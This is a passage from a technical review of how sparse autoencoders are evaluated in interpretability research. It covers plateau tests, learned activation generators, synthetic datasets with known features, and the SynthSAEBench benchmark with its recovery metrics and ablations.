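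Each comparison needs a control for distance. If shuffling a few weak strengths moves the vector a distance of only 3, the vector probably stays on the original plateau whether or not the strengths matter. The researcher could move the same real activation by the same distance in a covariance-matched direction, and check whether changing the latents shrinks the plateau more.

It would also help to push in other directions, since Giglemiani and colleagues only pushed their assembled vectors towards covariance-matched random activations.

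### One layer of one small model

Giglemiani and colleagues point out that they tested a single layer of GPT-2 small and changed only the last token. They also used one SAE and passages of ten tokens. Nobody seems to have repeated the plateau test on assembled activations in a larger model since. Nonaka cites the result in his thesis proposal but plans to look for plateaus in small residual networks rather than improve the recipes.

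Repeating the test might give a different result. In the Llama, OLMo and Qwen models that Finlayson and colleagues studied, covariance-matched random activations also lay in regions where the output of a group of layers changed slowly. If that is also true of the models' final output, a test like the AP step might not distinguish even these random activations from real ones. Researchers would then have to look for the boundaries between plateaus instead.

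Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested individual SAE latents in a newer model, Gemma-2-9B. They pushed real activations along pairs of the 33 most active latents at layer 2. The exponent p averaged 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47), compared with 2.03 for random directions. An exponent above 2 means that a push along one latent ends the plateau sooner than a comparable push along a mixture of two.

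This fits the idea that the latents are reasonable and the recipes combine them badly. It's far from proof, because the 33 latents were the most active ones of a different SAE in a different model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also didn't build any activations from them.

### Learning the distribution instead of writing a recipe

Researchers can train a network to produce activations instead of guessing which statistics matter. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for two of Meta's Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They collected a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of each model and trained a diffusion model on them. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. Luo and colleagues call theirs a Generative Latent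 Prior, or GLP.

In training, they rescale the activations, take one of them, z0, and mix it with a noise vector ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z0 + t ε, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes z_t and t as input and learns to predict the velocity ε − z0, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, the researchers start from pure noise at t = 1 and follow the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. For a single number with z0 = 3 and ε = −1, the mixture halfway is 1 and the velocity is −4. Starting at −1 and going back from t = 1 to t = 0 gives −1 + 4 = 3, the original value. In practice, different activations can produce the same mixture, so the network learns an average velocity over the possibilities and has to correct the direction at each step.

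This uses no dictionary and does not assume that features are directions. In principle, the network can learn which features occur together, how strong they usually are and how long the vectors should be, if these properties show up in single activation vectors.

Luo and colleagues checked the quality of the samples mainly with the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of vectors are. If the sets have means μ1 and μ2 and covariance matrices Σ1 and Σ2, it is

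FD = |μ1 − μ2|² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1 Σ2)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. They compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones, and did the same for SAE reconstructions:

| Vectors compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP samples (largest GLP for each model) | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

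The samples did better than the reconstructions even though the reconstructions started from real activations and the samples from noise. Luo and colleagues also plotted real and generated activations along the two directions in which real ones vary most. With at least 20 generation steps, the two sets of points looked much the same. They conclude that the samples are nearly indistinguishable from real activations.

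These checks are close to useless for predicting whether activations will pass the plateau test. The Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and the covariance, so covariance-matched random activations would score about as well as a second sample of real ones, yet they failed the plateau test in GPT-2. SAE reconstructions have a worse Fréchet distance and passed the same test. The plot of two directions can reveal clusters that the Fréchet distance misses, but the SAE reconstructions looked realistic in such a plot too.

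In another check, Luo and colleagues replaced activations in Llama 8B and measured how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose. It rose by 0.051 with their replacements, compared with 0.198 with an SAE's reconstructions. They made each replacement by mixing a real activation with an equal amount of noise and having the GLP repair it, so much of the original information remained. Like the reconstruction control in GPT-2, this tests vectors that began as real activations rather than free samples.

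Luo and colleagues used the GLP in a way that bears on the assembled activations, though they didn't test for plateaus. Researchers often steer a model by adding a multiple of an SAE latent's direction to its activations, but a large multiple tends to make the text incoherent. For 500 randomly chosen latents in Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues added noise to the steered activation and used the GLP to remove it. This improved the trade-off between the text's fluency and how strongly it expressed the latent's concept, both rated by a language model. They suggest that steering with latents fails partly because it produces unrealistic activations. If so, a usable direction can still give a bad result when the rest of the vector doesn't match it, which is also the most likely problem with the recipes.

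One could apply the same repair to an assembled activation before the plateau test. If a plateau appeared while most of the chosen latents stayed active, comparing the vector before and after the repair would show what the recipe had left out. But a plateau would be expected if the GLP simply turned the vector into something close to an ordinary real activation.

With free samples, researchers could also test whether an activation must fit the surrounding text to have a normal plateau. The GLP models each token's activation separately, without information about that text, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. A sample might therefore be realistic but not fit the passage a researcher inserts it into. If such samples had normal plateaus, fitting the passage wouldn't be necessary, and the recipes' problem would lie in the vectors themselves. If they didn't, the result would be harder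 to interpret, because the cause could be either the poor fit or errors in the distribution the GLP learned.

*UniSteer* (2026) partly removes this limitation. Its generator uses the same kind of path between noise and activations, but also takes a text condition, the layer and the token position as inputs. It is designed for steering, but a similar generator could produce activations for a specific layer and token position.

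Even a generator that passed the plateau test wouldn't provide ground truth, because its samples come without a list of directions and coefficients. To score an SAE against correct answers, researchers still have to choose the features themselves.

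## Small synthetic datasets with known features

Researchers began scoring SAEs against invented features before SAEs were common in work on language models. An early example is Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from December 2022 by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They tested whether an SAE finds the directions that generated its data or just some set that reconstructs the data well, and were slightly surprised that it found the directions that generated the data.

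### Conjecture's data and score

The team drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. They wanted some features to be more common than others and some to occur together, so they chose the active features for each sample in several steps:

1. Draw one number per feature from a normal distribution in which the features are correlated.
2. Convert each number to its percentile in the standard normal distribution, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
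3. Multiply the values by a factor that shrinks exponentially from the first feature to the last.
4. Rescale all the values so that the intended number of features is active on average.
5. Use each value as the probability that its feature is active, and give each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1.

Suppose the random draws for two correlated features are 1.0 and 0.8 in one sample. Their percentiles are 0.84 and 0.79. If we ignore step 3 and step 4 multiplies the percentiles by 0.05, the features are active with probabilities of 4.2% and 3.9%. If the draws in another sample are −1.0 and −0.8, the probabilities are 0.8% and 1.1%. The two features therefore tend to be active in the same samples.

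To score an SAE, the team looked up the most similar latent for each true feature and averaged the similarities. They called this the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(d_i, w_j)

Here d_i is the direction of true feature i, w_j is the direction of latent j, and N is the number of true features. A score of 1 means every feature has an exact match. The score is somewhat lenient because several features can share a latent. If two features are perpendicular and one latent points halfway between them, it is the best match for both and the score is 0.71, although the SAE has found neither.

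The SAEs recovered nearly all the features when the sparsity penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. With a lower penalty, an SAE could reconstruct the data well and still learn the wrong directions, so the team couldn't choose the penalty by reconstruction error. Larger dictionaries also needed a higher penalty, at least partly because the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, which Sharkey later called a silly choice.

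### How much carried over to a small language model

Calculating the MMCS requires knowing the true features. The team therefore looked for signs of good recovery that don't require this knowledge, checked them on the synthetic data, and then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer.

| Sign | Synthetic data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
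| Reconstruction error and sparsity penalty | Both stayed flat over the range where the SAE recovered the features | No clear optimum |
| Similarity between dictionaries of different sizes | Highest when the smaller one had the true number of latents | Low, so dictionaries often learned different directions |

Both sets of results showed a visible limit above which the penalty was too high, but they otherwise differed too much for the team to tell whether it had found the model's features.

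The team listed many possible reasons. The dictionaries might have been too small or the training too short. Real activations might contain noise, or features that vary in direction. MLP activations are also mostly positive, whereas the synthetic ones could be negative. Because the team found no dead latents, they estimated, very tentatively, that a model 256 dimensions wide might have over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many people read too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained.

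In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge switched to a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. The results from this model looked much more like those for synthetic data. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show which of the possible reasons caused the earlier mismatch, because the new model differed from the old one in many ways.

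### Changing one thing at a time

Synthetic data are more useful for finding causes when researchers vary a single property and then check the effect in real models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) did this for dead latents in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders trained with the same settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In models whose autoencoders had many dead latents, some entries of the activation vector were large and nearly constant across all inputs.

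To test whether this offset was the cause, they generated activations with 50 dimensions and 100 random feature directions. Exactly five features were active in each sample. Each had a strength of 0.5 plus the absolute value of a standard normal draw. The researchers then added the same constant to one entry of every vector, and measured the size of the offset by

γ = |μ| / |σ|

where μ is the mean activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. At γ = 40, the constant works out at about 125, while the average strength of an active feature is 1.3.

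Before training, the biases are zero, so latent i with encoder direction w_i receives the input

w_i · a = w_i · μ + w_i · (a − μ)

The first term is the same for every activation a. If it is −10 and the second term never exceeds 3, the latent never fires, so it receives no gradient and training can't adjust its encoder weights. Latents with a large positive first term fire on every activation. In a TopK SAE, they also take the k available places each time, so latents with smaller positive pre-activations die as well.

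From this, Simon and colleagues derived the share of latents whose input is always negative at the start:

share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when a latent counts as dead if it never fires on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives practically no dead latents at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 42% at γ = 20. The share approaches 50% as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. Competition in a TopK SAE raises this limit to 99.2% if 64 of 8,192 latents can be active. The synthetic results closely followed the formula for negative inputs, and they followed a similar formula for competition once γ was above about 3.

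An SAE can in principle solve the problem by learning the mean as its constant offset b_dec, but this takes a long time. For γ up to 5, the offset reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 training steps. For γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead. When b_dec was frozen at γ = 20, latents that had only lost the competition still revived, but those with negative inputs stayed dead permanently, which confirms that the SAE must learn the mean before they can revive.

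Setting b_dec to the mean before training fixes this. At γ = 40, it left almost no dead latents and raised the MMCS from 0.38 to 0.97. The lower score is barely above the roughly 0.35 that 100 random directions in 50 dimensions would get.

The synthetic results mostly held in real models. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead from negative inputs and 0.89 with the share dead from competition. In ESM3, a protein model, individual latents captured 73 of 187 biological concepts well without centering and 127 with it. Centering changed little in GPT-2 because its offset is small.

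Centering didn't prevent dead latents in every model. In Evo1, a model of DNA, 58% of latents were dead after training even with centering. Four of its 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions in which activations vary most) account for 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions can't compete. The synthetic activations vary to a similar degree in all directions, so they couldn't have revealed this second cause of dead latents.

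This study could check its explanation on real models because counting dead latents doesn't require knowing the true features. But computing the MMCS does require knowing them, and the count of biological concepts is only a rough substitute for the MMCS.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues set a much harder task. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Active features had log-normal strengths with parameters 0 and 0.25, so most were fairly close to 1. On average 20 features were active, in two versions of the data:

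- In the constant version, every feature was active with a probability of 0.625%.
- In the variable version, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to about 1 in 16, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

The low recovery rates described earlier (under 10% for three of the four SAE types) come from the variable version. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which makes their high explained variance less surprising. In this version, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. Explained variance gives most weight to those features, while the recovery rate counts every feature equally, whether it appears once in 16 samples or once in 300,000.

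That explanation doesn't apply to the constant version, where all features are equally common. The same three SAE types still explained about 67% of the variance. But for the BatchTopK SAE, which limits active latents per batch instead of per input, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because its strict limit on each input allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

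The features are also very crowded. If an encoder had all the true directions and read each feature by projection, interference would give about 50 absent features a reading at least as high as the typical strength of an active one, though only 20 features are active. In the data of Simon and colleagues, the comparable number of absent features is about 0.2. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore be hard for an SAE's simple encoder to use here, which may be one reason three of the four types ended up with a different one.

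### Frozen directions on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues also compared their restricted SAEs with ordinary ones on probing and causal editing. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Latent directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
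| Latent directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. The causal editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone. For instance, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French.

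In significance tests by Korznikov and colleagues, which covered two models and two SAE types, the fully trained SAEs were better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones is too strong, because their headline comparison uses different restricted versions for different metrics, and no single version matched the trained SAEs on every metric.

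The version that did best overall was also fairly free to learn, since its latent directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that these latents have practically no chance of closely matching a given feature, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

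The probing results are more convincing. Completely frozen directions scored 0.69, so a good probing score is little evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem with random language models rather than random SAEs. The usual quality metrics for these models were broadly similar to those for trained models.

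TopK's advantage on synthetic data didn't appear on Gemma, where restricted TopK SAEs also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the advantage is an artifact of the simple synthetic data. But they had just argued that the metrics used on Gemma don't measure whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, TopK could be recovering more of Gemma's features without scoring higher.

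### What each SAE design assumes

The datasets described so far are all built from sums of feature directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on data with other shapes and found that each SAE design did well on the shapes it assumes.

The argument starts from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. In ReLU SAEs, and in JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs can therefore assign a latent to a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its value is among the largest, so its region also depends on the other latents and looks like a set of pyramids around the origin. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK always uses the same number of latents, which is a disadvantage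 if some concepts need more dimensions than others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits with clusters of points, where each cluster stood for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin and others closer to it. A straight line can cut off an outer cluster, but not an inner one with other clusters around it. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the concept is present):

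F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 for a separable cluster and at most 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK SAEs performed about equally on both, but not very well.

The second dataset had five clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of directions. The other designs used more latents for the more complex clusters and explained over 80% of the variance for nearly all of them.

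The team also designed an SAE for such data, SpaDE, in which latents compete according to how close the input is to each latent's learned point. It reached an F1 of 1 on both types of cluster in two dimensions. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, it had latents that identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower. In an image model, it had the most specific latents for all ten object classes.

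### The circularity objection

These results suggest an objection to the standard recipe, which generates data with the same formula as an SAE's decoder. An SAE may score well only because its designer and the person who generated the data made the same assumption. A ranking of methods on such data may likewise favor the ones whose assumptions fit it best, even if they would do worse on a language model.

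The details of a generator can also favor one SAE design over another. Simon and colleagues always activated exactly five features and set k to 5, which is ideal for a TopK SAE. This doesn't affect their question about the offset, but it would matter in a comparison of TopK with other designs.

Some features of real models don't fit the recipe. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions with methods that treat them as points. Reconstructions built from directions can extend outward without limit, while those built from points stay within a bounded shape between the points. This choice affects what counts as recovering a curved concept.

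SpaDE's success is open to the same objection. The test data were clusters, and SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. Each point also belonged to only one cluster. It's unclear how much of SpaDE's advantage would remain in superposition, where many features are active at the same time.

The best reply is that data which favor SAEs can still show where SAEs fail, which is the reasoning behind Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound test. Korznikov and colleagues found such failures, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains how they can arise. Its data strictly follow the linear representation hypothesis, but in one example with four features, the loss was close to zero even though no learned direction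 matched a true one.

Tang and colleagues also show how training can get stuck. Suppose two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are never active together, and an SAE has two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. If the first latent has the direction (0.5, 0.5) and fires with strength 1 for either feature, and the second never fires, then each feature is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce this error. A better solution that fits the SAE's assumptions perfectly would use the second latent, but gradient descent doesn't move towards it because that latent gets no gradient.

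However, a failure on synthetic data is weaker evidence about language models if the synthetic task is harder than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would be even harder, because their features were independent and real ones are correlated. But realistic data might also be easier in one respect, because fewer absent features might look active. If GPT-2 small has 100 active features out of 20,000, as Heimersheim assumed, and they are equally strong, about 56 absent features would look as strong as an active one, much as in the synthetic data. If only 21 are active, as in the SAE that Giglemiani and colleagues used, there would be practically none. Nobody knows which number is closer, so it's hard to say how far the low recovery rates apply to GPT-2.

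## SynthSAEBench, a synthetic model with 16,384 known features

Researchers have mostly built a new synthetic dataset for each study, which makes it hard to compare SAEs from different studies. SynthSAEBench is meant as a common test. Its standard version has 16,384 features with very unequal frequencies. Some tend to occur together, and many depend on a more general feature, as "poodle" depends on "dog".

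Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because tests on language models are noisy. The usual test suite, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), evaluates SAEs trained on language models in eight ways. Its scores can vary so much between runs that they hide small improvements. Chanin later estimated, in a forum post called *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, that properly checking a single design change on a language model can easily cost over $1,000 in computing. Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

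### From random numbers to an activation

For each sample, the generator draws a number g_i for every feature from a standard normal distribution. Feature i fires if its number is above a threshold:

z_i = 1 if g_i > Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), and 0 otherwise

Here p_i is the intended firing frequency, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. If p_i is 1%, the threshold is 2.33, because a standard normal draw exceeds 2.33 in 1% of cases.

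The numbers for different features are correlated, so some features tend to pass their thresholds together. To avoid storing a full table of 268 million correlations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build each feature's number from 25 random draws that all features share and one draw of its own. Features with similar weights on the shared draws fire together more often. Their weights make the correlations weak, typically about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire on 1% of samples, a correlation of +0.05 makes them fire together about 40% more often than they would by chance.

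Each feature that fires then gets a strength from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, with negative values set to zero:

c_i = z_i ReLU(μ_i + σ_i ε_i)

The generator next imposes a hierarchy, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, it sets "poodle" to zero whenever "dog" is zero. It works from the top of each tree downwards, so switching off a feature also switches off everything below it. Siblings exclude each other, so if "poodle" and "husky" would both be active, the generator keeps one of them at random. It then multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean, so a "dog" feature 20% stronger than usual makes "poodle" 20% stronger too.

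These rules would make the children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities beforehand. Suppose "dog" should fire on 10% of samples, and "poodle" and three other breeds on 2% each. Because "poodle" can stay active only when "dog" is active, the generator raises its probability from 2% to 20%. To make up for samples where "poodle" loses out to a sibling breed, it multiplies the 20% by 1 plus the expected number of competitors, 0.6, which gives 32%. If the draws are independent, "poodle" ends up active on 1.97% of samples.

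The last step adds a constant vector to the usual weighted sum of directions. Before sampling, 100 small optimization steps push the randomly drawn directions slightly apart.

### Which settings come from real models

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | Same as Pythia-160m, a small open language model |
| Length of activations | 28 on average, standard deviation 5 | Roughly matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m |
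| Number of features | 16,384 | Compromise between size and speed |
| Firing frequencies | 40% down to 0.05%, falling roughly with the square root of rank | Power-law shape suggested by natural data, numbers chosen |
| L0 | 34 | Follows from the frequencies and the number of features |
| Mean strengths | 5 for the most common feature, 4 for the rarest | Chosen |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root | Chosen |
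| Correlations | 25 shared draws, scale 0.1 | Chosen |

Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees hold 10,880 in total (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give 10,884). The other 5,504 features have no parent or children.

Only the number of dimensions and the length of the activations match measurements on a particular model. Matching the length doesn't narrow down the other settings much. For example, 34 nearly perpendicular features with a strength of 4.5, plus a constant vector of length 10, give a length of √(34 × 4.5² + 10²) ≈ 28, but 136 features with half the strength would give the same length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they don't know how many features, or how much correlation, hierarchy and superposition, would be realistic.

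SynthSAEBench measures superposition by taking each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging these values. The result is about 0.15, which the paper compares to the value for a billion random directions in a model with about 2,000 dimensions. But real features may overlap more than random directions. In the GPT-2 SAE that Giglemiani and colleagues used, two latents active at the same time had an average similarity of 0.29.

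Interference is still mild by one important measure. Projecting samples onto the true directions would make an absent feature look as strong as a typical active one only about once in 60 samples, compared with about 50 times per sample in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. The main difficulty in SynthSAEBench is therefore learning the directions rather than reading the features once they are known.

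### How MCC and F1 work

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) scores the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with true features, using each latent and each feature at most once, and choose the pairing with the highest total similarity:

MCC = (1/M) Σ |w_j · d_i|, summed over the matched pairs

Here w_j is the direction of a latent, d_i is the direction of its matched feature, and M is the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller. For example, if the features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the latents are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the first latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both features but can be matched with only one. The second latent is matched with the other feature, with a similarity of 0. The MCC is therefore 0.35, whereas Conjecture's mean max cosine similarity would count the first latent twice and give 0.71.

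With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, the average covers 4,096 pairs, so the score doesn't fall just because most features have no latent. Even a useless SAE scores above zero, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use F1 to measure how well each latent's firing detects the feature whose direction it matches best. Suppose a feature is active on 20 of 1,000 samples, and its latent fires on 25 samples, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 15/25 = 0.6, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents. Two latents can have the same best match, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report what share of the latents track different features.

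### What the SAEs recovered

They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Two of the types work differently from those described so far. A Matryoshka SAE contains several smaller SAEs, and here the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents each had to reconstruct the activation on their own. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks its latents one after another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give exact scores at two L0 values in their documentation:

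| SAE | F1, L0 25 | MCC, L0 25 | Variance explained, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | MCC, L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 77.9% | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 79.2% | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 79.5% | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 0.556 | 0.604 | 76.5% | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 83.5% | 0.444 | 0.675 |

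Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, but their lead depended a lot on L0. The lead over BatchTopK shrank from 0.15 at an L0 of 25 to 0.04 at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK also had a slightly higher MCC. At low L0, many Matryoshka latents almost never fired.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better F1 of some SAEs at an L0 of 20 to feature absorption. If an SAE's poodle latent also covers "dog", the dog latent can stay off when the poodle latent fires, so the SAE needs fewer active latents than there are active features. If its L0 is as high as the number of active features, some latents fire when they shouldn't. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents can't rely on a later poodle latent, so a dog latent among them has to fire for poodles too.

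The settings may also have helped Matryoshka SAEs. The levels of the trees contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features, and three of the nested SAEs are exactly the same sizes as the first three levels. But this match can't fully explain the Matryoshka SAEs' lead, because they also led on trees with two children per parent and six levels below the root.

No SAE in the paper came close to detecting features perfectly. To test whether the features could be detected from the activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. They had some advantage over the SAEs, since they learned from the true labels and their thresholds were tuned for F1. But a probe is a projection followed by a threshold, much like a latent in a JumpReLU SAE, so this kind of encoder could detect features far better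 than the trained SAEs did.

### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and recovers badly

A Matching Pursuit SAE starts with the activation as the remainder r. It picks the latent w with the largest projection onto r, subtracts that part, and continues with what is left:

r ← r − (w · r) w

It repeats this k times, where k is the chosen L0. If w and r have cosine similarity c, a step removes a fraction c² of the remainder's squared length. Every step therefore improves the reconstruction, whether or not the chosen latent matches an active feature.

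At an L0 of 25, the SAE activates 25 latents on every sample. If only 15 of the features it has learned are active, the other ten latents are whichever ones overlap with the rest of the activation. BatchTopK can use fewer latents on such a sample and more on another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of superposition by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions made the features overlap more, which lowered the explained variance of every SAE type except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell.

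A rough calculation explains this. In 1,536 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random latents has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a random remainder, so one pick removes less than 1% of the remainder's squared length and ten picks remove about 8%. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.23, so one pick removes 5% and ten remove about 40%. Crowding therefore makes it easier to find a latent that fits the remainder by accident. Training then rewards directions that reduce the remainder, even if they correspond to no feature.

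The explained variance in the table supports the same conclusion. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 active features, and an SAE that represented all of these and no others would explain roughly 77% of the variance. Matryoshka SAEs are close to this. A much higher figure is a bad sign in this benchmark. Matching Pursuit explains 83.5%, so it must be fitting part of the other 12,288 features with latents that don't represent them cleanly.

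Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders overfit easily, which might be why simple ones are hard to beat. Later results limit this claim. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes asking Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to improve the benchmark scores. With occasional suggestions from him, it raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that corrects its first estimate over a few steps. The extra steps helped at first, but using more than three made recovery worse while improving explained variance, a sign of overfitting.

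### The other ablations

The overall pattern, with Matryoshka best at recovery and Matching Pursuit best at reconstruction, mostly survived when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed other settings:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlations | Explained variance rose for most types, F1 fell slightly, MCC was mixed |
| Different number of shared draws (1 to 100) | Practically none |
| Lower firing frequencies | Similar pattern |
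| Deeper trees | Similar pattern |
| More variable strengths | MCC rose and F1 fell; standard SAEs had the best MCC at the high end |

The small effect of correlations isn't strong evidence that correlations matter little. According to the paper's appendix, the generator reduces the weights on the shared draws if they would otherwise account for all of a feature's variance. With 25 shared draws, this should happen once the scale exceeds about 0.13, so the upper half of the tested range, up to 0.25, probably produced the same correlations. Even at those settings, the typical correlation would be only about 0.08.

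Variable strengths make features harder to detect because a barely active feature looks like interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think variable strengths also make directions stand out more, which would explain the higher MCC. They don't know why standard SAEs benefit most.

### Does failure here predict failure on language models?

According to the lower-bound argument, the benchmark is an easy case because its features are linear by construction, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model.

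That inference also requires real activations to be at least as hard for SAEs in other respects, which is doubtful. Chanin writes in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* that they intentionally made the benchmark difficult for SAEs. For example, a child feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not, and real concepts may be less rigid.

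The ablation with variable strengths shows how the argument can go wrong. Judged by MCC, standard SAEs are the worst of the five in the standard setting but the best when strengths vary more. Real strengths may well be uneven. In the GPT-2 activations that Giglemiani and colleagues examined, one latent had about half of the total strength, whereas a typical active feature in SynthSAEBench has about 3%. The unevenness in GPT-2 could come from differences between latents rather than variation within each one, so it doesn't show that standard SAEs would do best there. But it does mean that a low rank in the standard setting isn't enough to dismiss a method.

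The argument is stronger when the cause of a failure is understood and likely to be present in language models too. Matching Pursuit's failure fits this description, because its extra picks would produce accidental matches in any crowded space. A failure that appears under every plausible setting would also be stronger evidence than one seen only at the default values.

### Is the design of SAEs the bottleneck?

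Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs struggle even when the linear hypothesis, that models represent features as directions, holds exactly. They conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs rather than the hypothesis, which people often suggest is wrong when SAE results are disappointing.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported for the SynthSAEBench data. The probes showed that a linear encoder could read the features, and later changes to the SAE raised F1 on the same data. So it's wrong to assume that linear features are enough for SAEs to work well.

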